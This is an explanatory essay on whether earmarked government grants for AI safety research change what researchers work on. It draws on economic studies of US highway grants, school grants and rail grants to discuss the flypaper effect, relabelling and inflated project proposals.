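# How earmarked public funding shapes which AI safety research gets done

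## What earmarked funding is and how it could distort research

An earmarked grant is money that the recipient may spend only on a purpose the funder has named. Writers on public finance call it a categorical grant, and national governments have long used such grants to pay for roads, schools and medical care that lower levels of government provide. Since about 2023, several governments have also used them for AI safety research, often by naming a topic or technical approach and inviting researchers to compete for the money. Earmarking lets a government pay people to work on a problem it worries about, but it is harder to know whether more work on the problem follows. Researchers can move their other funds elsewhere, rename what they were already doing, drop a better project for a fundable one, or promise more than they can deliver.

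### What AI safety research is

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm as they grow more capable. It includes several research agendas, which are sets of linked questions and methods that people pursue over several years, based on different assumptions about what will work. Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal workings to find what causes its behaviour. AI control researchers assume that the model may be untrustworthy and build monitors, permissions and sealed computing environments to limit the damage it could do. Evaluators test what a model is able and inclined to do, including things its developers don't want it to be able to do. Formal verification researchers try to prove mathematically that a system meets a written specification. ARIA's *Funded projects*, the list of teams in Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, includes formal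 verification among the specialisms. These agendas require skills that barely overlap, so a funder who names one is choosing among people as well as ideas, and is betting that the chosen method will still matter for the systems of a few years from now.

### Who pays for it

Philanthropic funders disclose the most. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list kept by a grant-making platform, covers 13 funders. Together they expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, up from about $570 million in 2025. Both totals count some money twice because funders on the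 list also give to one another. The 2026 total is also partly uncertain. It includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had published no list of its AI grants by 1 November.

The choice of definition changes the funding totals even more than double counting does. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted only technical alignment and oversight projects and found about $12 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024, a fourteenth of the donor's own, broader figure for that year. Transformer is a news site that Open Philanthropy funds.

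Government funding is smaller and more scattered than philanthropic funding. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, one writer's dataset of events and grants up to June 2026, attributes $159 million to the UK AI Security Institute, $74 million to ARIA (Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency), $36.5 million to Canada, $20 million to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $19.7 million to Australia. These sums come to about $309 million over several years, less than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 alone, and part of the British figure paid for a government body rather than grants to outside researchers. The dataset's conclusion that government overtook philanthropy around 2023 does not hold once donors' own totals are included. Its comparison leaves them out to avoid counting grants twice.

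Companies probably employ a large share of the field's researchers, and their spending is the hardest to see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI developers report how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers only one company and one week, and Anthropic cautioned that it does not measure total effort, because safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Counting published papers is also unreliable because the leading companies rarely publish the research that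 improves their best models, as a commenter on the forum post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out, so there is no sound total to compare the safety papers with.

The three sources of money also mix. Manifund records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies back the UK AI Security Institute's grant scheme, the Alignment Project. It also records that the chipmaker NVIDIA committed compute valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. No one has a total for the field that covers all three sources without double counting.

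### The range of funding terms

Funders vary in how tightly they restrict what recipients work on. Targeted calls, also known as thematic grants or requests for applications, are among the most restrictive arrangements. They are competitions whose topic the funder sets. One current example is AI Forge, an American programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the NSF. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) covers interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). It divides these areas into specific challenges, each with a "driving question" for university teams to answer. One challenge is to find the cause of a failure that emerges only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals. Awards in the programme's second cycle run to about $1.5 million over one year. Private donors also issue targeted calls. Schmidt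 Sciences, a science foundation, ran three on AI safety in 2026.

In a responsive-mode grant, the researcher proposes the topic and the funder judges the proposal. A block grant leaves more to the recipient, who receives money for a broad area and decides how to divide it. General support from philanthropists is similar. For example, Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work in AI safety.

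The effect of an earmark depends on how the money is distributed as well as on how broad the earmark is. Center for the Study of Federalism's *Categorical Grants* (2006) distinguishes formula grants, which are distributed by a numerical rule such as population or poverty, from project grants, which applicants compete for. The United States also has a hybrid, in which a formula divides the money among the states and state officials then hold a competition. Competitions reward the applicants who describe their work most attractively, an incentive that a formula alone doesn't create. AI Forge, like most earmarked research funding, awards its money by competition.

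A matching grant pays a fixed share of whatever the recipient spends. When the Center described Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, the federal government covered between 50% and 77% of a state's costs, so a state at the upper end paid 23 cents for a dollar's worth of care. A matching grant therefore lowers the price of the activity it funds, whereas a fixed grant only adds to the recipient's budget.

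Outcome-based funding pays when someone achieves a stated result. It includes prizes, milestone payments and advance purchase commitments, in which a funder promises to buy a product that does not yet exist. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between rival AI developers. An outcome-based funder specifies the result and leaves the method open, but it has to be able to tell when the result has been achieved, which is difficult when the goal is a safe AI system.

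### Where an earmarked pound goes

Money is fungible when the recipient can move it between uses, either because the terms allow it or because the recipient can shift other money in response. Suppose a research group spends £1 million a year, including £400,000 on interpretability, and would put 40% of any extra money into interpretability. A government then gives it £300,000 for interpretability only.

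Standard economic theory treats the group as simply £300,000 richer. With a budget of £1.3 million, it would want to spend its original £400,000 plus 40% of the extra £300,000, or £520,000, on interpretability. The grant covers £300,000 of that, so the group spends only £220,000 of its own money on interpretability and moves the other £180,000 elsewhere. The whole grant is properly spent on interpretability, but total spending on the subject rises by only £120,000, the same increase that an unrestricted gift of £300,000 would have produced.

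At the other extreme, the group keeps spending its own £400,000 as before, and total spending on the funded purpose rises by the full £300,000. Economists use the term "flypaper effect" when a grant raises spending on its purpose by more than an equal rise in the community's private income would. They have measured this effect in American highway and school grants. For the research group, any rise above £120,000 would count as a flypaper effect.

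An earmark constrains even a perfectly calculating group when the grant exceeds what the group would have spent on the topic anyway out of its enlarged budget. For a grant of size *G*, that means *G* > £400,000 + 0.4*G*, so the grant must exceed about £667,000.

| Grant for interpretability | What the group would choose to spend on it | Own money left in the topic | Actual rise in spending on the topic |
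|---|---|---|---|
| £300,000 | £520,000 | £220,000 | £120,000 |
| £500,000 | £600,000 | £100,000 | £200,000 |
| £667,000 | £667,000 | none | £267,000 |
| £1,000,000 | £800,000 | none | £600,000 |

In the last row, the group would rather spend £800,000 on interpretability but has to spend £1 million. This is the only row where the restriction itself changes anything, and it adds £200,000 to what the group would have spent on interpretability with an unrestricted gift.

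The less interest a recipient already had in a subject, the smaller the earmark needed to change its research. A university laboratory that would never have worked on interpretability has no money in the subject to withdraw, so even the first pound of an earmark changes what it studies. Established safety groups are best placed to absorb an earmark without changing course, but only if they have unrestricted money, since a group funded entirely by restricted grants can move very little of its money.

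Funders can also shift money. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, secured more than $30 million of commitments in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). If a government paid for one of the topics such an organisation covers, its donors could reduce their share and spend the difference on another group, and the organisation's own accounts would not show where that money had gone.

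Money is not always the scarce resource. Coefficient Giving reports having more promising projects than people to work on them. When researchers are scarce, a grant can raise spending on its intended area by the full amount and still draw researchers away from other work. Displacement is a fall in other spending or other research caused by a grant, and the harm it does depends on the value of the work displaced.

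### The case for earmarks, and the case against

The main argument for earmarks is that some topics would be underfunded without them. Kraprayoon (2025), in the policy memo *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, argued that companies fix the failures that lose them customers or expose them to lawsuits, and neglect the rest. The memo's examples of what they neglect are basic research into unexpected model abilities, protection of AI infrastructure against hostile states, and failures that arise among many interacting agents, where nobody is clearly liable. DARPA makes the same case for its own list of challenges, which it describes as underfunded because they lack immediate commercial payoff. Neither document measures the shortfall, and both come from people who want the money spent. The argument is still reasonable, and it fits the history of reinforcement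 learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. The method began as safety research and turned out to be commercially useful, so governments had no need to earmark money for it. Papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*.

Researchers who choose their own topics may pass over work the public needs because they have private incentives. A doctoral student who hopes for a job at an AI company has good reason to pick a method that AI companies already use, and an academic who needs publications will avoid a question that may take six years to yield one. A grant for a neglected topic pays them for the risk of working on it.

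Earmarking also helps with accountability, because legislators who fund a specific purpose can later ask what became of the money. This is harder with block grants, since no one promised to use the money in a particular way. The Center for the Study of Federalism traces American categorical grants to the Morrill Act of 1862, which gave states public land to sell to fund colleges and required yearly reports to Congress. The Federal Aid Highway Act of 1916 added project applications, progress reports and audits.

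Earmarking, however, requires the official who writes the call to know which approach deserves the money a year or more before the results arrive. The people best able to judge this are usually the researchers the call is meant to steer. AI also changes quickly, so DARPA plans to revise its challenge list every six months. This is sensible, but a list that changes twice a year is an awkward basis for a research agenda that needs five years. Interpretability grew without much earmarked money. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 34 papers in 2020 and 657 in 2025, against roughly $1 million in grants itemised for the subject. Company salaries and general support surely paid for much of that growth, but a field can still change direction quickly without earmarks when researchers find a method promising.

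Earmarks can also fund a topic because it has political supporters rather than because it is neglected. The Center for the Study of Federalism calls the design of a categorical grant a political decision that reflects the balance of power among governments, and there is little reason to think research earmarks are less political.

Competitive earmarks also tempt applicants to relabel or inflate their projects. Relabelling, which takes the least effort, means describing existing work in the funder's terms without changing it. For example, a team that already studies the causes of model behaviour could add "mission-critical settings", a phrase from AI Forge's materials, to its proposal and carry on as before. Project inflation takes more effort and means enlarging a project's scope, cost or claimed benefits because a grant will pay for it.

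Kraprayoon's memo tries to combine the advantages of both approaches by having government name the priorities and then vary the terms, with small, fast grants for basic research and purchase commitments where engineers can define a clear milestone. To support fast grants, the memo cites an earlier NSF scheme in which more than 10% of projects led to transformative results. This is evidence for small, fast grants, but not for or against having the funder choose the topic.

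Both cases assume that earmarks change what researchers work on, though neither side dwells on this. If all the earmarked money leaks into other work, it can neither rescue a neglected topic nor pull researchers away from a better one, and its main drawback is paperwork. The more effectively an earmark redirects research, the more it can distort it. Assessing any given programme therefore depends largely on measuring this effect, which requires evidence on four questions.

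1. **Did the money add to work on the topic?** The answer requires the recipient's total effort on the subject, and other funders' too, set against what they would have done without the grant. The grant's own accounts cannot supply it.
2. **Did researchers change direction, or only relabel?** Titles and abstracts are weak evidence, because they are what an applicant would change first. Methods, collaborators and the problems people go on to solve are better.
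3. **Did applicants promise too much?** Here the test is to compare the costs, scope and benefits in the proposal with what the project delivered.
4. **Could the money move when the evidence changed?** The length of the awards matters, and so does any power to stop or redirect them. A power that no one has ever used counts for less than one that has already ended a project.

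## US highway and school grants: does earmarked money stay where it is put?

Since the late 1960s, economists have studied what governments do with grants, mostly using American data on roads and schools. The US federal government gives money to states and school districts, which also collect their own taxes. A state that receives a highway grant can build more roads, or it can build the roads it had already planned and cut its taxes.

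### How economists found the flypaper effect

In papers from 1968 and 1969, James Henderson and Edward Gramlich tried to explain local budgets as the choices of a representative citizen. They treated a lump-sum grant, whose size does not depend on what the recipient spends, as extra income for the community, like the research group's £300,000 in the earlier example. If residents would spend 5 cents of each extra dollar of income on public services, about 5 cents of each grant dollar should also go to those services, and the other 95 cents should return to residents as lower taxes.

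The data were very different. In *The Flypaper Effect*, Inman (2008) reported typical estimates of 2 to 5 cents of extra public spending per dollar of private income, and 30 cents to a full dollar per dollar of grant. Gramlich's colleague Arthur Okun said that money seemed to stick where it hit, and called this a flypaper effect. Inman found more than 3,500 papers on the subject.

When taxes are proportional to income, a grant of one dollar per resident is worth *h* dollars to the voter who decides the budget, where *h* is that voter's income divided by the average income. The grant should therefore raise spending *h* times as much as a dollar of the voter's own income would. The deciding voter usually earns less than the average, so *h* is usually below 1, which makes the puzzle slightly worse. The estimates in Inman's review imply a ratio between 6 and 50.

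### Highway grants

The early studies mostly assumed that nothing about a state influenced the size of its grant. Knight (2000), in *The Flypaper Effect Unstuck*, argued that this was wrong because members of Congress bargain over highway money and the bargaining favours states that already want roads.

In Knight's model, a committee chair proposes how to divide a fixed federal budget and needs a majority to pass it. Every state pays an equal share of the tax that funds the budget. A state that would have spent that much on roads anyway loses nothing when its taxes come back as a road grant, so a relatively small grant can win its vote. A state with little interest in roads wants a bigger grant, to compensate for getting money it can spend only on roads. The chair therefore directs grants to the states that already want to spend heavily on roads. States with large grants will then also have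 high road spending, even if a grant dollar affects spending no more than any other dollar.

Knight illustrates this with Boston's Big Dig, which moved an elevated highway underground. Massachusetts conceived the project in 1983, and House Speaker Tip O'Neill, a Massachusetts Democrat, secured federal money for it in 1985. Between 1991 and 1998 the state spent $6 billion on it, more than on all its other highways combined. Grants and spending rose almost in step, but both rose because the state wanted the tunnel.

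To separate the two, Knight used an instrument, which is something that affects a state's road spending only by changing the size of its grant. Political power seemed suitable. North and South Dakota are similar in size and population, but only South Dakota had a member on the House transportation committee, and the committee earmarked six times as much for projects there as in North Dakota. For each chamber of Congress, Knight recorded the share of a state's members on the committee that authorises highway money, the share in the majority party, and their average length of service. He used these six measures to predict each state's grant, then compared road spending with the predicted grant instead of the actual one, so that only the part of the grant due to political power could affect the result.

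Highway aid is formally a matching grant in which the federal government pays 80% or 90% of a project's cost. But the matching stops at a cap, and nearly all states spent beyond it, so at the margin the money worked like a lump sum.

Knight's data cover 47 states from 1983 to 1997. A simple comparison gives $1.69 of extra road spending per grant dollar. Controlling for lasting differences between states and for factors such as the number of vehicles lowers the estimate to 97 cents. With the political instruments, it falls to 12 cents, which would mean that states cut their own road spending by 88 cents for every federal dollar. A dollar of private income raised road spending by about 1 cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 12-cent effect of grants.

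The 12-cent estimate is unreliable, though. The political measures predicted grants poorly, and the three House measures had the wrong sign, with stronger delegations getting less. Senators from states that want roads may also seek seats on the transportation committee, which would reintroduce the bias Knight was trying to remove. When he used only Senate measures and left out committee membership, the estimate rose to 44 cents and he could no longer rule out a full dollar. In his favour, weak instruments tend to pull an estimate towards the uncorrected figure, and his main estimate was still low.

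Knight's result was influential, and the Congressional Budget Office came to assume more displacement when it assessed federal grants. In *The Road of Federal Infrastructure Spending Passes Through the States*, Leduc and Wilson (2022) obtained Knight's data, reproduced his estimate of 12 cents, and then changed the method in steps. Taking the grant figures from another federal source made little difference, and adjusting for each state's prices raised the estimate to 30 cents. Adding year effects, which remove anything that affected all states at once, such as a recession, raised it to 54 cents. Extending the data to 2018 raised it to $1.61.

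Leduc and Wilson also replaced the political measures with the sums that federal formulas assign to each state. The formulas use three-year-old road statistics, such as interstate lane-miles, and predict grants far better than political power does. With this method, they estimate that each federal grant dollar raised highway spending by $1.16 in the first year and about $1.30 over six years. An increase of more than a dollar is plausible because a state that accepts an 80% grant for a new project has to add 25 cents of its own to each federal dollar.

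| How the study isolated the effect of grants | Years | Extra road spending per grant dollar | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison (Knight) | 1983–1997 | $1.69 | $1.03 to $2.35 |
| Lasting state differences removed (Knight) | 1983–1997 | $0.97 | $0.86 to $1.08 |
| Political power (Knight) | 1983–1997 | $0.12 | −$0.70 to $0.94 |
| Political power, with year effects (Leduc and Wilson) | 1983–1997 | $0.54 | −$0.02 to $1.09 |
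| Political power, with year effects (Leduc and Wilson) | 1983–2018 | $1.61 | $1.07 to $2.16 |
| Federal formulas, with year effects (Leduc and Wilson) | 1983–2019 | $1.16 | $0.96 to $1.36 |

The ranges are too wide for the political instruments to have settled the question for Knight's own period. Both the 12 cents and the 54 cents are compatible with no effect, and the 54 cents is also compatible with a full dollar. The case for stickiness therefore rests on the later years and the formulas, and the formulas are open to doubt too. Senator Patrick Moynihan said of one highway bill, "You don't have a formula here, you have 50 negotiated numbers." Leduc and Wilson reply that the formulas have changed little over time, so shifts in political power can't have altered them much. On balance their evidence is stronger than Knight's, and most highway money probably ends up as additional highway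 spending. But Knight is still right that places that receive grants differ from places that don't, and a study that ignores this can't be trusted.

### School grants

Title I, the largest federal programme for American schools, pays districts according to how many poor children they have. Districts are supposed to spend the money on extra help for pupils at risk of failing. Title I's effect is hard to measure because poverty determines the grant and also limits what a district can raise itself.

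Gordon (2003), in *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?*, avoided this problem by using the fact that the Title I formula relied on census counts of child poverty, which the government updated only once every ten years. When the 1990 counts replaced the 1980 counts in the 1993 school year, some districts' grants jumped and others' dropped, although poverty had been changing gradually. Gordon calculated how much each grant would have changed because of the new counts alone and used that as her instrument. Her sample had about 7,000 districts, split almost evenly between predicted gainers and losers.

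In the first year, an extra dollar of Title I funding raised a district's total revenue by 98 cents and its spending on teaching by $1.40. Both estimates are imprecise, and neither differs reliably from a dollar, so the first-year results alone would have looked like a full flypaper effect. After three years, districts had little or no more to spend than they would have had without the increase, because local governments had cut their own contributions. The effects after two years were generally about midway between the first-year and third-year results.

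Congress had tried to prevent this with a "maintenance of effort" rule, which penalised a district if its state and local revenue fell below 90% of the previous year's. But Title I supplied only about 2% of the average district's spending, and close to 10% in the most dependent districts, so a district could cut its own revenue enough to offset a whole year's increase in Title I money without coming near the limit. Some districts had earlier diverted the money more directly. In 1970, lawyers acting for children in Bernalillo, New Mexico, complained that their district was using Title I to pay for arts and crafts, on the theory that these improved "small muscle" coordination.

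Title I added more to school spending when it was introduced in the South in the 1960s. *Local Responses to Federal Grants* (Cascio, Gordon and Reber, 2013) found that a dollar of Title I raised school spending there by 50 cents in the average district, and by more where the district had less scope to cut local taxes.

The newest evidence suggests that school districts now offset Title I grants by cutting capital spending instead of their day-to-day budgets. Lee's *Supplanting or Supplementing?* (2026) used data from 2008 to 2017 to compare districts just above and just below 15% child poverty, the threshold for one part of Title I. It found no sign that districts with the extra grant cut their own contributions to day-to-day budgets. Their capital spending, however, was lower by 6% to 7% of the average, mainly because they built less and borrowed less for building. Lee's explanation is that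 states now watch operating budgets closely and leave construction mostly alone. Another possible explanation is that the government has updated poverty figures every year since 1999, which makes grants harder to predict and plan around. The threshold comparison doesn't test either explanation directly, but both are plausible. If the first is right, checking only the budget line that a grant was meant for could miss cuts made elsewhere.

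### A Swedish grant with no strings

Dahlberg, Mörk, Rattsø and Ågren (2008) studied a Swedish grant rule that gave substantial extra aid to municipalities that had lost more than 2% of their people to out-migration over ten years. Those just under the threshold received none. Municipalities just above and just below it should be much alike in other ways, so the grant probably explains any jump in spending between them. The study covered 284 municipalities from 1996 to 2004. According to Inman, spending rose by the full amount of the grant, local taxes did not fall, and the effect lasted.

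The Swedish aid was unconditional, as the survey *On the effects of intergovernmental grants* (Lago, Lago-Peñas and Martinez-Vazquez, 2024) notes, so municipalities could spend it on anything. The result therefore shows that money given to a government stays with that government, but it can't show that money given for schools stays in schools.

### Why money might stick

Inman sorted the proposed explanations for the flypaper effect into four groups and rejected three. The effect remained even in studies that classified grants correctly, although some economists had suspected that it came from researchers mistaking matching grants, which should raise spending more, for lump sums.

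Others suspected that researchers had left out something important about the communities. For example, richer residents may volunteer more, so their towns buy fewer services, which would make income's effect on public spending look smaller than it is. Inman responded by calculating an upper limit on that effect. An extra dollar of income raises public spending by the share of income already spent publicly, multiplied by the percentage rise in demand for each 1% rise in income. American state and local governments spent at most 15% of income during the period most studies cover, and demand for basic services probably grows no faster than income. An extra dollar of income should therefore raise public spending by 15 cents or less, and most estimates of the effect of a grant dollar are higher than that.

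He also pointed to windfalls that no state had lobbied for. Helen Ladd found that states spent 40 cents of each extra dollar of tax revenue that followed the 1986 federal tax reform, compared with 3 cents of a dollar of private income. Monica Singhal found that states spent 20 cents of each dollar from a legal settlement with the tobacco industry on tobacco control, while extra private income had almost no effect on that spending.

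A third group of explanations concerns voters, who may not know about the grant, may mistake it for a fall in the price of services, or may keep separate mental accounts for public and private money. Inman's best evidence against mental accounts comes from school districts in New York. Those with more than 20,000 pupils spent all of a grant, while smaller ones treated it much like income. If the cause were a mental habit that all voters share, the size of the district should not matter.

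That left politics, which Inman thought was the most promising explanation. Voters can't write a complete contract with the officials they elect, so officials have some freedom to spend a grant that voters would rather have had as a tax cut. Officials are harder to supervise in large governments, where the flypaper effect also tends to be larger. This is decent circumstantial evidence for the political explanation, although large districts differ from small ones in many other ways.

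Inman's political heading covers both the idea that officials escape their voters' control and Knight's bargaining model, which have opposite implications for a funder. If officials escape their voters' control, grants do raise spending. In Knight's model, grants go to places that already wanted the service, so part of the apparent effect isn't caused by the grants.

### Where the evidence stands

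Lago and colleagues describe a literature whose findings have changed more than once. The first studies to use instrumental variables, including Knight's and Gordon's, found a weaker effect. More recent work that exploits sudden changes or thresholds in grant formulas has mostly found the effect again, with spending rising by close to the full amount of the grant in Italy, the Netherlands and Germany. But state grants to New Hampshire schools raised education spending by less than 20 cents on the dollar, compared with 50 to 65 cents for earlier reforms across the United States.

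Much of the disagreement may come from the different time spans the studies cover. Helm and Stuhler (2021), whose German study the survey singles out, found that the flypaper effect is mainly a short-run phenomenon and that governments later behave much as standard theory predicts. Gordon's three-year pattern fits this, but the Swedish result and the six-year highway estimates don't. This may be because some recipients can adjust more easily than others. A school board sets a new budget every year, while a state that has started a bridge can't easily stop halfway. According to the survey, many studies also still use unreliable instruments, and too few separate short-run from long-run effects. Studies commonly find a first-year spending increase close to the size of the grant, but there is no single figure for how much of that increase remains later.

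### Earmarks as a means of accountability

Smart and Bird (2009), in *Earmarked grants and accountability in government*, argue that an earmark can be useful even when recipients can move money around so easily that total spending on its purpose barely changes. Where local voters have little control over their officials, a national government can use an earmark to apply some of the pressure that elections do not. National politicians can also use earmarked grants to show voters that someone is working on a problem they may worry about, such as health care.

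The second of these is an unflattering defence, since a grant can reassure voters without achieving anything. Smart and Bird offer reasoning but do not measure whether earmarks improve services. An example in Inman's review gives the idea some support. In Uganda, only 15 cents of each dollar of central government aid for schools originally reached them, because district officials kept the rest. After reforms that published the allocations and let village councils monitor the spending, the schools received 85 cents. The aid was meant for schools all along, but after the reforms people who cared about the schools could see how much was due and had the power to ask for it.

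Smart and Bird also suggest that an earmark suits a programme's early years, when the funder knows little about local needs and wants recipients to build something new, and that the funder can loosen the terms once the activity is established. Canada did roughly this with public health insurance, which began in 1966 with federal grants tied to provincial health spending and moved to a block grant in 1977. But when Canada created a new block grant for health and social services in 1995 to make federal costs predictable, the provinces kept pressing for more, and the yearly payment rose from $11.1 billion in 1997 to $28.1 billion in 2004.

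### From governments to laboratories

Much of the Title I money that disappeared from school budgets went back to local taxpayers, which was the largest diversion in the American studies. A laboratory has no voters and collects no taxes, so it will eventually spend nearly all of a grant on research or on running itself. It is still uncertain which research the grant pays for, and the proper way to judge that is to compare it with an unrestricted gift of the same size, as in the example of the £300,000 interpretability grant. None of these studies made that comparison for a recipient without taxes, so neither Knight's 12 cents nor Leduc and Wilson's $1.16 is a forecast for a laboratory.

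The conditions under which recipients divert earmarked money probably carry over to AI safety. Smart and Bird describe a study of Colombia, where national law dictates how municipalities divide their grants. Most municipalities spent extra money in almost exactly the legal proportions, but the large cities, which had substantial revenue of their own, were much more likely to shift it between programmes. AI safety groups with unrestricted money are probably also more likely to shift grants than groups without it. Wealth may also make diversion less likely, since Leduc and Wilson found that states with larger savings passed on somewhat more of their highway money, possibly because they were under less pressure to divert it.

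Laboratories can also redirect effort that doesn't appear in their accounts. A professor who wins a grant for formal verification can charge the right salaries to it but still put the best doctoral student on another problem and spend most evenings working on that problem. The school districts Lee studied seem to have adjusted where oversight was weakest, and in a laboratory, oversight is likely to be weakest over how staff spend their time.

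Knight's warning about who receives grants applies more strongly to research. States get highway money partly through formulas, but laboratories usually have to write proposals, and the winning teams are likely to be those already interested in the topic and good at it. They would have done some of the work without the grant, so comparing them with everyone else would exaggerate its effect. It would be fairer to compare applicants just above the funding line with those just below it.

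Timing is also a problem. Awards in DARPA's AI Forge programme run for about a year, and the school districts Gordon studied looked fully compliant after a year. A laboratory's response might appear only in its staff's next proposals, or in another donor's decision not to renew. That donor would be acting like the local governments that cut their school contributions once Title I money arrived.

Gordon drew a lesson from this for evaluators, who had often found that Title I pupils made no relative progress. If the grants had replaced local money, the pupils had received little extra teaching, so their test scores could not show whether extra teaching works. A government whose AI safety programme yields little will likewise not know whether the approach failed or the grants paid for work that would have happened without them.

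## Federal rail grants and research proposals: how subsidies inflate projects and promises

The highway and school studies take the size of a grant as given and examine where the money went. A city or laboratory that competes for a grant also decides what to propose, how much to ask for and what to promise. Project inflation (a descriptive name, not an established term in economics) can occur at this stage, in the scope, cost or claimed benefits. It includes understating the cost, which, like overstating the benefits, makes a project look like better value than it is.

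### Why a city builds a line that loses money

Suppose a rail line costs $100 million and brings a city $40 million in benefits. The city would not build it if it had to pay the whole bill. If the federal government pays 80%, the city pays only $20 million and comes out $20 million ahead. But if nobody outside the city benefits, the project still loses $60 million overall, because the city's $20 million gain is smaller than the $80 million federal taxpayers put in.

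When the federal share is *s*, the city gains from any project whose local benefits exceed (1 − *s*) times its cost. At 80%, the city gains if each dollar of cost brings it more than 20 cents of benefit. Adding a tunnel that costs $50 million and brings $15 million in local benefits therefore leaves the city $5 million better off. The city also has less reason to bargain, since it keeps only $2 million if it negotiates $10 million off a contractor's price. An open-ended matching grant thus encourages larger projects and higher costs even when every forecast is honest.

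The conventional defence of such grants, as Smart and Bird describe it, is that local spending also benefits outsiders. If people elsewhere gained $70 million from the line, it would be worth building, but the city would never build it alone. The city has the right incentive when the federal share of the cost equals the outsiders' share of the benefits, so an 80% grant suits a project with 80% of its benefits going to outsiders. Urban rail is unlikely to qualify. In *A Desire Named Streetcar*, Pickrell (1992) called its benefits "extremely localized".

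Pickrell, an economist at the US Department of Transportation, showed how the subsidies affected a choice in Buffalo, New York. The table uses the city's own 1977 forecasts. The yearly cost is the cost of construction, spread over the life of the assets, plus the cost of running the city's whole transit system.

| Option (millions of 1988 dollars) | Construction cost | True yearly cost | Local share under the actual subsidies | Local share under a fixed yearly grant |
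|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busway | 36 | 51 | 40 | 35 |
| Light rail on the street | 234 | 67 | 41 | 51 |
| Light rail in a tunnel | 478 | 87 | 45 | 71 |
| Heavy rail in a tunnel | 532 | 91 | 46 | 75 |

Heavy rail cost $40 million a year more than the busway, but local taxpayers would have paid only $6 million of the difference. With a fixed grant of $16 million a year, whatever the city built, they would have paid the full $40 million. Buffalo built a light rail line with almost five of its six miles in tunnel. Officials also wanted jobs and the prestige of a rail system, so Pickrell did not claim that a fixed grant would have changed the decision. But with a fixed grant, they would have had to argue openly that the jobs and prestige were worth the extra money.

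### The forecasts behind eight rail projects

Pickrell then compared forecasts with results for rail projects in Washington, Atlanta, Baltimore, Miami, Buffalo, Pittsburgh, Portland and Sacramento. He used the forecasts that local officials had when they chose rail over the alternatives. Only Washington's system carried more than half the passengers forecast, and it fell 28% short. Baltimore and Portland carried somewhat less than half, and the other five less than a third. Construction overruns ranged from 17% in Sacramento to more than 150% in Washington. Operating costs in Washington and Atlanta were as much as three times the forecast.

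Little of the overspending came from projects growing in scope after the decision. Track length, the number of stations and the share in tunnel mostly changed very little between planning and construction. Delays mattered more because they added years of inflation, which accounted for over half of the overspending in four cities. The rest came mainly from underestimating the work or its price. If the subsidies enlarged these projects, they probably did so earlier, when officials chose a tunnel over a busway.

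Pickrell checked whether wrong assumptions about population, downtown jobs, fares, parking charges and bus connections explained why ridership fell short of forecasts. Even with generous estimates of how strongly passengers respond to these factors, the wrong assumptions explained less than half of the shortfall everywhere except Buffalo, where they could explain all of it. The rest of the shortfall came from problems with the models or with how people used them.

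Pickrell's comparison is not entirely fair to the newest lines. Sacramento's forecast was for 2000, but he had data only for 1990, so the line had ten more years to attract passengers. The timing favored Washington, where construction ran nine years late and downtown employment grew by nearly 25% in the meantime. Simon's *Let's Make Forecast and Actual Comparisons Fair* quotes the American Public Transit Association questioning the motives behind Pickrell's earlier government report on these projects.

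Pickrell put most of the blame on the grant rules. Cities competed with each other for federal money, and a city with a modest forecast could lose to one that exaggerated. When a project went over budget, the federal government usually paid most of the difference, covering two-thirds or more of the overrun on six of the eight projects. Sacramento, the first city to face a fixed dollar limit on its federal funding, had the smallest overrun, which fits his argument but is only one case.

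Portland's officials seem to have cared little about the forecasts once they had made their choice. In 1978 four local governments voted unanimously for the most ambitious light rail option, based on a draft study. In the final version of the study, the construction estimate was 22% higher after adjusting for inflation, expected operating costs had nearly doubled, and the ridership forecast had dropped by almost a third, but none of the four governments publicly discussed reconsidering.

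Pickrell also criticized local taxes that voters had earmarked for transit. This money involved no federal match, but it could go only to transit, so a rail line never had to compete with schools or police for it. He thought this protected weak projects from the yearly scrutiny that other spending gets. An earmark can lower standards this way even when the recipient pays the full cost.

### Lies, optimism and selection

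Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) made the case for dishonesty more bluntly, and with a larger sample, in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*. They compared the final costs of 258 transport projects, worth $90 billion, with the estimates at the time of the decision to build, adjusting for inflation. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of cases, and the average overrun was 28%. Rail averaged 45%, bridges and tunnels 34%, and roads 20%. They reasoned that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true figure, and concluded that the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying". They are more careful in the body of the article than in that summary, and say they do not have final proof, which would require asking a large number of forecasters about their intentions.

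They also speculated about why road estimates were better. Most American highway money reaches the states by formula, so a state road department divides a fairly fixed budget and wants to know what projects really cost. Rail lines, bridges and tunnels more often have to win approval, sometimes from voters. If this is right, competition for money is a large part of the problem. But a tunnel is also harder to price than a road, and their data cannot separate the two explanations.

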